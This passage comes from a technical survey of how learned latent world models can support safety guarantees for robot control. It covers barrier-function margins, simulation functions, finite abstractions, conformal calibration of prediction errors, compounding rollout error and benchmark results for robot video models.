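If this holds, the true system's latent state stays among values that no unsafe state can produce, so the true state is safe. The condition is easy to overlook because its failure doesn't show up in $L$, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$. For the encoder that omits the liquid level, the latent safe set covers only tilts below 5 degrees, where even a full cup doesn't spill. A barrier that holds the tilt under 8.9 degrees therefore fails the condition, no matter how accurate the model is.

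In the counterexample that Mootz and colleagues constructed, every latent state corresponds to at least one unsafe true state, so $\mathcal S_z$ is empty. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing, even though the model error is zero and the barrier inequality holds for every $\alpha$. Lutkus and colleagues acknowledge that whenever a safe and an unsafe state share a latent state, their construction excludes the safe one too.

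Computing $\mathcal S_z$ for the candy bag would require encoding every possible spill, with every shape of bag and arrangement of candy. The failure classifier instead uses a boundary fitted to 1,300 labeled recordings, which is a reasonable approximation but does not establish the inclusion.

### Building the margin into the filter

As it stands, the theorem allows $h$ to go negative. A designer who wants the true system to stay where $h\ge 0$ can ask for more from each action:

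$$h(f_z(z,a))\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(z)+L\gamma .$$

The extra $L\gamma$ offsets the largest effect the model error can have. Adding it amounts to enforcing the shifted barrier $h-L\gamma/\alpha$. Mootz and colleagues warn that the barrier inequality must then hold at the new boundary, and a robot that could satisfy it at the old boundary may be too weak to do so at the new one. LatentCBF's inequality has the same form, with its buffer $\epsilon$ in place of $L\gamma/\alpha$. Setting $\epsilon=L\gamma/\alpha$ would justify the buffer, provided the learned value function satisfied the barrier inequality.

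Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate the shift with two simulated vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One drives in a straight line at a speed of 1. The filter controls the other, which can move in any direction. Six numbers describe the two positions and headings, and the encoder keeps three of them, the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. Nothing in this example is learned. A disturbance can push the controlled vehicle at a speed of up to 1, and the latent model omits it, so $\gamma=1$.

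The barrier is the distance between the vehicles minus the distance to enforce. It changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, so $L=1$. With $\alpha=2$ the margin is

$$\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}=\frac{1\cdot 1}{2}=0.5,$$

and the filter must enforce $4.5+0.5=5.0$. To see the mechanism, suppose the disturbance always pushes the vehicles together, which is what Lutkus and colleagues simulated. At a distance of 5 the barrier is zero and the filter only asks that the predicted distance not shrink, so the true distance shrinks at a speed of up to 1. At 4.5 the barrier is $-0.5$, and the filter demands a predicted separation speed of at least $2\cdot 0.5=1$. That exactly offsets the disturbance, and the vehicles come no closer. In the simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its target without breaking the 4.5 limit, although its unfiltered controller would have done so.

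A higher rate would shrink the margin. With $\alpha=10$ the filter would need to enforce only 4.6, but the sufficient wheel speed in Lutkus and colleagues' proof would rise from about 0.39 to 1.66. Both speeds are within their limit of 5. The example is a clean check of the arithmetic, and its $\gamma$ is exact because the researchers chose the disturbance. The encoder keeps the one quantity that defines safety here, so the inclusion condition requires no margin beyond the half unit.

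### A learned encoder for the cartpole

The harder test used a learned model of a cartpole, which is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. The controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Lutkus and colleagues trained an encoder to reduce these four numbers to two, along with latent dynamics and a decoder. The training data were short simulated runs with mostly random pushes. They found that penalizing prediction errors over several steps was critical for getting a low single-step error.

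They then designed a standard linear controller on the latent model and fitted a Lyapunov function $W$ to the result, so this example concerns settling near a target. The transfer works just as it does for a barrier:

$$W(E(x_{t+1}))\le \rho\,W(E(x_t))+L\gamma .$$

The shrinking and the error balance at $W=L\gamma/(1-\rho)$. From any start in the valid region, the system settles toward that level, and it can't leave once inside. The estimates were $L=25.60$, $\gamma=0.0183$ and $\rho=0.85$, which give

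$$\frac{25.60\cdot 0.0183}{1-0.85}\approx 3.13 .$$

The largest level set of $W$ that fits inside the region where the estimates apply is $W\le 6.71$. So if a cartpole starts with $W$ at 6.71, $W$ should approach 3.13 or less. After 20 steps (0.4 seconds), the bound on $W$ is about 3.27.

Even a prediction error of 0.0183 makes the guarantee useless below nearly half of the region's full height. With the same $L$ and $\rho$, an error of 0.04 would push the bound past 6.71 and leave no guarantee. A slower decay of $\rho=0.95$ with the original error would also leave no guarantee, because the bound would be about 9.4.

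Part of this is slack in the proof. The product $L\gamma$ covers the worst case, in which the largest prediction error occurs where $W$ is steepest and points in the steepest direction. When Lutkus and colleagues computed directly how much the error changed $W$ along their trajectories, the bound fell to 1.93. The general formula therefore gave a bound about 60% too high, which is modest for a worst-case bound. The simulated cartpole did better than either bound, converging from a larger set of starting states than the theorem covers and to a smaller region around upright.

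Lutkus and colleagues say that these numbers do not prove anything about the cartpole. They estimated $\gamma$ and the validity of $W$ on grids of points, and they took the regions where those estimates should hold from simulated trajectories. A grid can miss the worst state, so the true $L$ and $\gamma$ may be larger. In a footnote, they present the case study as an illustration of how the theorem would apply if someone had formally verified its preconditions.

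A low value of $W$ also only partly constrains the true state. The latent state has two dimensions and the cartpole's physical state has four, so the physical state can change in some directions without changing $W$. In the simulations, the cartpole converged to upright along those directions too, but the theory doesn't explain why.

Mootz and colleagues repeated the exercise for a barrier that keeps the cart on its track, with 30 encoders that they had trained to preserve the cart's position. The model-error margin averaged 0.345 at $\alpha=4$. At $\alpha=1$, the same errors would require an average margin of about 1.4, which exceeds the barrier's maximum value of 1. With a second margin included for discarded information, which does not depend on $\alpha$, part of the track remained usable for 3 of the 30 encoders at $\alpha=1$, 19 at $\alpha=2$, 29 at $\alpha=4$ and all 30 at $\alpha=8$.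 These figures are also estimates from samples. They suggest that the choice of the rate $\alpha$ can determine whether a guarantee covers any states at all, even when the encoder and its errors stay the same.

### Comparing whole trajectories

The question of when a smaller system can stand in for a larger one is much older than world models. Tabuada, Ames and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate reduction of dynamical systems*, trace it to Routh's work on mechanical systems with symmetry in the 1860s. In an exact reduction, projecting the true motion gives precisely the motion of the reduced system, which is the case $\gamma=0$. Few systems allow this, so Tabuada and colleagues asked for something weaker. The projected true trajectory $\mathbf x(t)$ and the reduced trajectory $\mathbf y(t)$, both started from the same point, should stay within a fixed distance of each other for all time:

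$$\|\text{proj}(\mathbf x(t))-\mathbf y(t)\|\le\delta .$$

One of their examples is a pendulum hanging from a cart on a spring. They drop the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, which leaves an ordinary damped spring that is easy to solve. The real cart's motion is complicated, but it stays near the spring's spiral toward rest.

Lutkus and colleagues do not need a bound on whole trajectories, which would require stronger assumptions. The discarded part, here the pendulum, must remain bounded. The kept part must also be incrementally stable, meaning that two copies of it stay close if they start close and receive similar inputs. The top-heavy cup fails the second requirement without correction, since any small difference in tilt doubles at every step. The one-step approach avoids this requirement by re-encoding the state and relying on the barrier condition for recovery, but its guarantee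 covers only the quantity the certificate tracks. Tabuada and colleagues' result bounds the entire projected trajectory.

### Carrying a certificate over with a simulation function

Control engineers often design safety for a simple model and then need it on a complicated machine. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, do this with a simulation function. Write $M(z,x)$ for a nonnegative measure of the mismatch between a state $z$ of the simple model and a state $x$ of the machine. $M$ is a simulation function if it bounds the difference between their outputs, and if some rule for translating the machine's actions into the model's makes $M$ shrink over time. The transferred barrier is

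$$b(x)=h(\Pi(x))-\phi\big(M(\Pi(x),x)\big),$$

where $\Pi(x)$ is the model state that best matches $x$, and $\phi$ converts mismatch into margin.

When all the rates are proportional, the margin can be too. Suppose the mismatch shrinks at a rate $c_M$, the barrier has rate $\alpha$, and imperfect matching changes the barrier by at most $c_r M$ per second. Then $\phi(M)=kM$ is large enough if

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{c_r}{c_M-\alpha}\qquad\text{with } c_M>\alpha .$$

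With $c_M=3$, $\alpha=1$ and $c_r=1$, this gives $k=0.5$, so a mismatch of 0.2 requires a margin of 0.1 and a perfect match requires none. This is an advantage over $L\gamma/\alpha$, which imposes the worst-case margin everywhere, even in states where the model is accurate. However, the mismatch must decay faster than the barrier is allowed to fall.

The demonstration used a simulated quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles, with a safety filter designed for a point that can accelerate in any direction. The planned path would have hit obstacles, but the filtered flight missed them all. This is weak evidence for the margin, because the best-matching point always has exactly the quadrotor's position and velocity, so $M$ and $\phi(M)$ are zero throughout. The proof also applies the barrier inequality to every action, but a control barrier function only ensures that some action satisfies it.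 A quadrotor can thrust along only one axis of its body, so whether it always has a suitable action must be checked separately.

A further obstacle applies to learned latent models. The natural choice is to use the encoder as $\Pi$ and measure mismatch by $M(z,x)=\|z-E(x)\|$, which makes $M$ zero at every matched pair. The theorem allows no dynamics error where $M$ is zero, at least in the direction that changes the barrier, so a model with a persistent error $\gamma$ doesn't qualify. Such a model would require a less obvious simulation function. Bousias and colleagues call constructing these functions a key challenge and leave learning them from data to future work.

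Researchers have made progress on that for other classes of model. In *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control*, Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) compute a reduced model, a simulation function and the translation rule together from one noisy recording of an unknown linear system. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) does something similar for nonlinear systems, including a circuit with 20 state variables. Both methods need recordings of the state itself, which are unavailable for a bag of candy.

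### Checking a finite map of the latent space

A third approach uses no certificate function. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) divides the latent space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the true system might make that move. The resulting graph, called a finite abstraction, contains every possible behavior and probably some impossible ones. Ordinary model-checking software can then find the cells from which every path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell. All true states that encode to such a cell are safe.

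Drawing the arrows correctly is the hard part, because the next latent state may not be a function of the current one. Reed and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two true coordinates:

$$x^+=x+y,\qquad y^+=0.1x-y,\qquad z=x+y .$$

Adding the first two equations gives $z^+=1.1x$, which depends on $x$ and not just on $z$. The true states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both encode to $z=1$, but their next latent states are 1.1 and 0, respectively. A model that predicts a single value must be wrong by at least 0.55 for one of them. This error puts a lower bound on $\gamma$ that more training with the same encoder cannot remove. Reed and colleagues instead predict a set of next states, using a form of Gaussian process regression that gives an error bound with each prediction.

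They also address how to find the latent safe set, and object that Lutkus and colleagues offer no sound method for doing so. They use an encoder whose outputs are convex functions of its inputs, with further constraints on its layers. This lets them sample points from an unsafe region, encode them, take the convex hull of the results and enlarge it slightly. With high probability, the enlarged hull contains the encoding of the whole region. In the experiments, the stated confidence for this sampling step is at least 99.99%. The error bounds on the dynamics rest on a separate assumption about how smooth the true motion is.

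| System | Reduced to | Share of latent space verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions | 2 | nearly 100% |
| 6 dimensions | 2 | 100% |
| 6 dimensions, with an obstacle | 2 | 47% |
| 26 dimensions | 2 | 48% |

The largest case is a robot with a neural network controller that steers around obstacles using 24 simulated range readings. Building the graph took about 6,200 seconds on average. Without the reduction, the same kind of analysis ran for 3,064 seconds on the smaller 6-dimensional system and verified only states already at the goal. The method is conservative, since in the 6-dimensional test with an obstacle, about 60% of the trajectories from cells marked as hopeless reached the goal safely.

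Reed and colleagues list as limitations that their method requires a convex encoder, assumes no noise and cannot design a controller. For robots that plan from images, the size of the latent space is probably a bigger limitation. With ten cells along each axis, a two-dimensional space needs 100 cells and a 26-dimensional one would need $10^{26}$. The candy-bag model has 98,304 dimensions, and its image encoder was trained in advance without any convexity constraint. Of these approaches, only $L\gamma/\alpha$ works for such a model without redesigning it, and it still requires a $\gamma$ that holds in every state in the enlarged set.

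## Measuring the prediction error

Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 held-out steps of the candy-bag arm through the world model and compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of the images that followed. The error is 0.01 on 995 steps and 0.5 on the other five, when the candy slides inside the bag. The average error is then about 0.012, the 99% quantile is 0.01, and the largest error is 0.5. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the margin $L\gamma/\alpha$ is about 0.025 if the engineer uses the average for $\gamma$, 0.02 if she uses the quantile, and 1 if she uses the largest error.

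The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues requires the largest prediction error over a whole region, not just over 1,000 recorded steps. An average or a quantile is much easier to measure but supports a weaker guarantee.

| Measure of error | What the engineer needs | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a region | Errors on a grid of states, and a limit on how fast the error changes between them | A safety proof with no time limit |
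| Average | Data from the policy that will run | A statement about that policy's average performance or average risk |
| Quantile | Held-out errors that are exchangeable with the new ones | Safety over a fixed number of steps, with a chosen probability |

### Covering a region with a grid

Write $e(x)$ for the error at a true state $x$. A finite number of measurements can't bound $e$ everywhere unless something limits how much it changes between them. If it changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, then

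$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal D} e(x)\ \le\ \max_i e(x_i)+L_e\,r ,$$

where the $x_i$ are the grid points and $r$ is the greatest distance from any state in the region to its nearest grid point. For the cup, with the tilt in tens of degrees, the error is $0.1|z|$, so $L_e=0.1$. Fifty evenly spaced tilts between $-9$ and 9 degrees put every tilt within 0.018 of a grid point. The bound is therefore about 0.092, and the true worst case is 0.09.

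Testing on a grid works well for one number, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 points per axis, the cartpole's four-number state needs $50^4$, or 6.25 million, points. A simulator can test that many, but a physical robot testing one point per second would take 72 days. A latent state of 192 numbers, which is small for an image encoder, would need about $10^{326}$ points. The grid would also leave larger gaps, because the center of a cell is one grid spacing from its corners in four dimensions and about seven spacings in 192.

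Most vectors of 192 numbers match no camera image, so the engineer only has to cover those the robot can produce. That set may be far smaller, but nobody has a list of its members, and the engineer can't arrange a bag of candy to produce a chosen latent state and measure the error there.

The constant $L_e$ is also a problem. Software can bound how steeply the encoder and the latent dynamics change, because their weights are known, but $e$ also depends on the true motion. When a gripper is about to lose hold of the bag, a tiny difference in the grip determines whether the bag falls, so there is no useful constant near that point. The model's errors are probably largest there too. A worst-case bound is realistic for a system with few variables and smooth motion, but not for the candy bag.

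### Average errors and the value of a policy

Training minimizes an average error, so it would be convenient if an average were enough. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, worked out what it can support. They compared the value of a policy in the real environment with its value in a latent model. Value here means the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor $\beta$ per step, which is different from the safety filter's $V$, the smallest future margin. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the error in the predicted reward and $\varepsilon_P$ the error in the predicted next latent state. If both are worst cases over all states and actions, then

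$$|Q(x,a)-\hat Q(E(x),a)|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon_R+\beta L_V\,\varepsilon_P}{1-\beta},$$

where $Q$ is the true value, $\hat Q$ the value in the latent model, and $L_V$ the Lipschitz constant of the latent value. Each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_R+\beta L_V\varepsilon_P$, and the discounted sum of these errors gives the factor $1/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.99$, $L_V=1$, perfect reward predictions and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, the two values can differ by 0.99.

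Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure these worst cases in a large task, because data from many regions are missing. They therefore prove a second version with averages on both sides, taken over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. Training can reduce these averages directly. But this version bounds only the average error, so errors in rare states can still be large. If the policy spends a share $p$ of its time in some state, the error there can be as large as the average error divided by $p$. With an average error of 0.001 and a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps, the error there can be as large as 10. A yank that makes a spill unavoidable is likely to be rare, at least under a policy good enough to deploy.

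Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, extended the average bound from rewards to the probability of reaching a failure. Their latent model has finitely many states, so standard model-checking software can compute its failure probability exactly. The discounted failure probability in the real environment then differs from the model's, on average over the policy's own states and actions, by at most

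$$\frac{\beta\,\bar\varepsilon_P}{1-\beta} .$$

A simple estimate of the loss $\bar\varepsilon_P$ is one minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next, averaged over all steps of the run. When the environment is random, this slightly overstates the loss, which is safer than understating it.

With $\beta=0.99$ and a loss of 0.001, the bound is 0.099, so a failure probability of 1% in the model could mean an average of about 11% in reality. By Delgrange and colleagues' formula, estimating the loss to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 2.2 million steps, and the remaining uncertainty could add another 0.099 to the bound. Reducing that uncertainty tenfold takes 100 times as many steps. They also assume that the encoder never maps a safe state and a failed one to the same latent state. They ensure this by including the safety labels in the latent state, which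 works only if every state can be labeled.

Later work kept the average loss and changed how the policy is learned. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains the policy and the latent model together, one room of a larger environment at a time, and gives a similar probabilistic guarantee for each result. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) examine what happens when the policy changes after the loss is measured. In their example, the old policy almost never takes a certain action, so the states it leads to barely affect the average loss. The model gives one of those states a reward of 20, although its true reward is negative, so the best policy according to the model goes straight to that state.

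Their remedy is to change the policy slowly. The new probability of each action, divided by the old one, must stay between $2-C$ and $C$ for some $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C=1.2$, an action that the old policy took once in 1,000 times can rise to at most 1.2 times in 1,000 before someone measures the losses again. A planner that searches thousands of action sequences and executes the one with the best score has no such restriction.

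### How planning selects the model's mistakes

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, identify the error that does matter to such a planner. Let $D(u)$ be the true distance from the goal after the action sequence $u$, and $\hat D(u)$ the distance that the model predicts. The planner executes $\hat u$, which has the smallest predicted distance, although another sequence $u^\star$ may be the best in reality. If $g$ is the largest gap between $\hat D$ and $D$ over all the candidates, then

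$$D(\hat u)\ \le\ \hat D(\hat u)+g\ \le\ \hat D(u^\star)+g\ \le\ D(u^\star)+2g .$$

The middle step holds because, of all the plans, $\hat u$ has the smallest predicted distance to the goal. The chosen plan therefore ends at most $2g$ further from the goal than the best one.

The average error over recorded data puts no limit on $g$ once any candidate leads outside those data, because a model can be exact at every recorded state and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. If the candidates stay within the data but visit some states more often than the recordings do, a weaker bound holds. For example, if the planner visits contact states up to 100 times as often as the recordings do, the mean squared error can be 100 times as large, and the root-mean-square error ten times as large.

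You et al. also tested whether average error tracks success in practice. On PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, they trained three models that differed only in their random seed. The validation losses lay between 0.0089 and 0.0103, while the success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all their runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between loss and success was 0.024. Prediction accuracy on the states that the planner reached correlated more strongly with success, at 0.62. This is suggestive, but there were only three seeds per setting, and choosing models by this accuracy did not beat choosing them by success rate. They also infer from the lemma that the correlation between loss and success must tend to zero, but this doesn't follow, because an average that gives no bound may still be a useful indicator on ordinary tasks.

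The number of candidates matters too. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) considers $N$ plans that are equally good in reality, with independent, normally distributed prediction errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the most flattering error, which for large $N$ is on average about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} .$$

RoboJEPA samples 4,096 sequences per round, and the prediction error of the one its planner chooses is typically about $4.1\sigma$. An engineer who measured errors on randomly chosen plans would find most of them below $\sigma$ and would seldom find one that large.

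For real planners, this calculation can be too high or too low. An error that all candidates share doesn't affect the choice, and about half of the squared error on the Metaworld manipulation tasks was shared. But the cross-entropy method draws new candidates around those that already look best, so it can concentrate its search on a flaw in the model, which the formula leaves out.

A video model that is accurate almost everywhere can still predict a contact that would not occur, and that one error may reverse the ranking of two plans (*World Action Planner*, 2026). *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* reports that such errors are more likely where data are sparse, and introduces a dataset of 427 hours and 210 tasks to study them.

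*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) instead defines model error as the failure rate that remains under the best possible planner with the same cost function and computing budget, and counts everything above that as search error. If a planner searches outside the training data and returns a plan that the model overrates, that is search error, because another planner could have avoided it. Model error, by this definition, also depends on the computing budget. Anyone who needs a $\gamma$ should therefore measure prediction errors on the plans that the actual planner selects, and measure them again after changing the planner or enlarging the search. Collecting those errors on a real robot means executing plans before anyone knows whether they are safe, so it is sensible to start with a simulator or a harmless stand-in for the candy.

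### Split conformal calibration

A quantile avoids both the impossible grid and the average that hides rare errors. Split conformal calibration finds a threshold that a new error exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. The engineer sets aside $n$ transitions that the model did not train on, computes their errors (the residuals) and sorts them, $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$. The threshold is

$$q=r_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,$$

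where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite, because there are too few data for the requested probability.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model. If the new residual and the $n$ old ones are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of all $n+1$, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$. With 999 old residuals and $\delta=0.01$, $k$ is $1000\cdot 0.99=990$, so the threshold is the 990th smallest. Using the largest of the 999 as the threshold raises the guarantee only to 99.9%, and no number of additional test cases makes the maximum a worst-case bound.

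If a bound holds with probability 99% at each step of a 20-step plan, the probability that it fails at some step can be as high as 20%. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the failure budget among the steps. To keep the total at 10% over 20 steps, each step gets $0.1/20=0.005$, and the threshold is the 995th smallest of the 999 residuals. The steps don't need to be independent, because the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. But long plans need a lot of data. With the same 10% budget, 999 residuals are enough for 100 steps, where the threshold is the largest residual, but for 101 steps the threshold is infinite. A quantile therefore can't replace $\gamma$ in a proof that covers all future time.

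A single threshold for every state is also larger than some states need, since the model may be accurate while the arm moves through empty air and inaccurate while the bag bends. Nath and colleagues train a second network to predict the size and shape of the error, as a covariance matrix $\Sigma(z,a)$, and calibrate the scores $e^\top\Sigma(z,a)^{-1}e$ instead of the raw errors. In one dimension, suppose the network predicts a spread of 0.1 in one state and 0.4 in another, and calibration gives a score threshold of 4. The allowed error is $\sqrt4$ times the spread, or 0.2 in the first state and 0.8 in the second. The coverage holds even if the second network predicts the errors poorly, though the allowed sets may then be needlessly large. Their planner carries these sets forward as tubes around the planned motion.

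The probability is an average over cases, so the bound may hold much less often in some of them. Suppose that 5% of steps involve contact. A 99% bound could hold every time in free motion and only 80% of the time in contact, since $0.95\cdot 1+0.05\cdot 0.8=0.99$. Calibrating contact steps separately would reveal this, provided there are enough of them and the robot can tell which kind of step is coming. The threshold $q$ also doesn't limit how large an error can be when it exceeds $q$. In the example with 1,000 steps, the 99% threshold is 0.01, but occasional errors are fifty times as large.

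Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to meet. Consecutive frames of one lift resemble each other, so 999 frames from ten lifts contain far less information than 999 frames from separate lifts. One remedy is to treat each lift as a single case and take its largest error as the residual. With 99 held-out lifts, the 90th smallest of these maxima bounds the error at every step of a new lift with probability 90%, and the budget doesn't have to be divided among the steps. The new lift must still come from the same source as the old ones and be no longer than they were.

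The planner also undermines this condition. Nath and colleagues assume that errors on the running system are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and they try to make this plausible by collecting calibration data from randomized rollouts with varied starts and goals. A planner that favors plans whose errors make them look better than they are can still produce worse errors than those rollouts. Recalibrating on the plans it chooses helps, but if the planner uses $q$ to decide which plans are safe enough, a new $q$ changes the plans, and their errors may differ again. Adaptive calibration, which adjusts the threshold while the robot runs, responds to this kind of shift after errors have appeared.

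### How one-step errors compound

All of these measurements so far start from an encoding of real images. In a 20-step rollout, every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already wrong. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the latent dynamics, the most that one step under the same action can multiply the distance between two latent states. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the encoded true latent state after $t$ steps. The next prediction inherits at most $K d_t$ from the old error and adds at most $\gamma$ of its own:

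$$d_{t+1}\le K d_t+\gamma .$$

Since $d_0=0$, the bounds on the first few errors are $\gamma$, then $\gamma(1+K)$, then $\gamma(1+K+K^2)$. After $T$ steps,

$$d_T\ \le\ \gamma\,\frac{K^T-1}{K-1}\qquad (K\neq 1),$$

and for $K=1$ the bound is simply $T\gamma$.

With $\gamma=0.01$ and $T=20$, the bound is about 0.57 for $K=1.1$, 0.2 for $K=1$ and 0.09 for $K=0.9$. After 50 steps, it reaches 11.6 for $K=1.1$, whereas for $K=0.9$ it never exceeds 0.1. When $K$ is above 1, a more accurate model lets the planner look only a little further ahead. If the planner can tolerate an error of 0.5 and $K$ is 1.1, it can plan 18 steps ahead with an error of 0.01 per step, and halving that error to 0.005 extends this to 25 steps.

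The formula can also be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every step stretches every error as much as possible. For linear latent dynamics with matrix $A$, You and colleagues replace the powers of $K$ with the norms of the actual matrix powers, which gives $\gamma\sum_{i<T}\|A^i\|$. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One application can more than double an error, so $K$ is about 2.1, and the formula gives about 3 million times $\gamma$ after 20 steps. But an error in the second coordinate moves into the first and then decays, so the sum of the norms is only about 9. Such temporary growth still matters to a planner with a short horizon, because the plan may end while the error is near its peak.

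*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a planning bound with a term that grows only linearly in $T$. The bound also involves a trade-off in the size of the latent state, because a larger state can represent the motion more closely but takes more data to learn. An engineer with enough recordings can avoid the extrapolation by running the model 20 steps forward, comparing the result with the encoding of what was actually recorded, and calibrating that error directly. This needs no $K$, but it uses more data per residual and must be repeated for each horizon.

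### Extending a measurement by symmetry

A single measurement covers more situations if the model has the right symmetries built in. A model is equivariant if transforming the scene transforms its predictions in the same way, so that turning the whole scene by 90 degrees also turns the predicted motion by 90 degrees. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, proves that such a model has exactly the same rollout error in every symmetric copy of a situation, however long the rollout. The proof requires that the encoder, the latent dynamics and the true motion all have the symmetry, and that the corresponding transformation of the latent space preserves distances. Only the basic symmetries need to be checked, because their combinations inherit the property. Wang confirmed the result for all 64 combinations of six independent symmetries with two positions each. Wang calls this a predictability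 certificate. It establishes where an error measurement carries over, but unlike a barrier function, it does not establish whether a system stays safe.

The theorem guarantees that the model's errors are equal across states related by a symmetry, but those errors can still be large. A model that is wrong by 0.5 about a bag facing north is also wrong by 0.5 about the same bag facing east. In simulated pushing, Wang's equivariant model had the same error at every orientation, while the error of a non-equivariant model seven times larger grew by orders of magnitude at orientations outside its training data. The candy bag task has few usable symmetries. Turning the bag about a vertical axis is a symmetry only if the arm's base and the cameras turn too, and tilting the scene is not a symmetry because of gravity.

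When the symmetry is only approximate, errors in symmetric copies drift apart, and Wang's second theorem describes how fast. If small differences grow by a factor $e^\lambda$ per step, a difference of $\varepsilon$ reaches a tolerance $\tau$ after about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. With 10% growth per step, $\lambda$ is about 0.095, and a difference of 0.001 takes 48 steps to reach 0.1. If differences neither grow nor shrink, new discrepancies add up in proportion to time, and if they shrink, the total settles at a fixed level. These are the same cases as $K$ above, equal to and below 1.

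The rate $\lambda$ can be estimated from the model itself and used to forecast how long the model's predictions will stay useful. Wang tested this on Lorenz-96, a standard chaotic system, with 40 variables and a limited number of new observations. When the equivariant model's estimate was used to time the observations, the forecast error exceeded the tolerance in a median of 10% of steps. Using the estimate from a model without the symmetry raised the median to 63%, because that estimate was about three times the true growth rate and the observations ran out too early.

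The method abstains when the data don't establish that $\lambda$ is positive. On PushT, the growth rate was near zero, and the local estimate explained only 2% of the variation in how rollout errors developed. Wang's theory predicts this failure, since the formula above breaks down as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The failure is still a serious limitation for robots that push and grasp, because their important errors often come from making or missing a contact rather than from steady growth.

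### Errors in current robot world models

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well seven current world models reproduce what happens when a robot or a human hand carries out a given series of actions. Given only the first camera images and the recorded actions, each model generated video of the rest of the episode. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Episodes with human operators lasted about two minutes, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed. A vision-language model judged whether the predicted image at the end of each attempt showed the real outcome, and a second score measured whether the arm and the objects were in the right places. When people compared pairs of predictions, they agreed with the benchmark's scores in 88% to 93% of cases.

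On the AgiBot G2 robot, the five models tested scored as follows out of 100, first over 30 seconds and then over the whole episode:

| Model | Correct outcome | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73, then 60 | 81, then 73 |
| IRASim | 56, then 42 | 54, then 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51, then 38 | 57, then 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53, then 38 | 54, then 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53, then 33 | 67, then 25 |

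The most worrying errors for safety are generated videos that show success when the real robot fails. In one example, the real gripper closes on nothing, but the video shows it picking up the fruit. This happened even though about 20% of the training data for this robot consisted of failed or clumsy attempts. The outcome score also pools successes and failures. Since about 60% of the attempts succeeded, a model that always showed success could score reasonably well while missing every failure. A score of 60 is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict a failed grasp.

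The models predicted the arm much better than the object it handles. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found the same gap in every model, on both robots and on human hands. This is because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's motion depends on friction, weight and contact. In one drawer task, the predicted motion scored 80.8 for position, but the video showed a drawer still open that the robot had actually closed.

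These scores can't serve as $\gamma$ because they come from video-generation models that predict up to two minutes ahead without a new image. A safety filter encodes a new observation every step or two, so its one-step errors should be much smaller. But the difference in accuracy between arm and object probably matters there too, because a latent error summed over all dimensions can be small even when the model predicts the arm correctly and the candy incorrectly.

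*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world. In an otherwise accurate model, the researchers added noise to the variable that indicates which of two goals is active. In 35 of 240 episodes the agent went for the wrong goal and ended in the hazard, and in 8 more it ran out of time. The model's total prediction error did not vary with these outcomes. For the candy bag, the engineer should therefore measure the error in the candy's position separately from the error in the arm's, which is possible only if the latent state still contains the candy's position.

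## Checking what the encoder leaves out

If the encoder has dropped the candy's position, comparing latent states can't show that the model gets the position wrong. The engineer has to look at a latent state's fiber, which is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to it. For the encoder that keeps the cup's tilt but drops the liquid level, a fiber contains every cup at one tilt, from empty to full. The full cup spills at a tilt 25 degrees smaller than the half-full one does, so a barrier function that is correct for the half-full cup overstates the full cup's safety margin by 25 degrees.

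The cup is a mild case, because nobody can fill it beyond the rim. Elsewhere the dropped quantity may grow without limit.

### A perfect model of a failing robot

The counterexample that Mootz and colleagues constructed has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only the first, so $z=x_1$. The first coordinate changes at the rate

$$\dot x_1=c\,x_2+u$$

and the second at the rate

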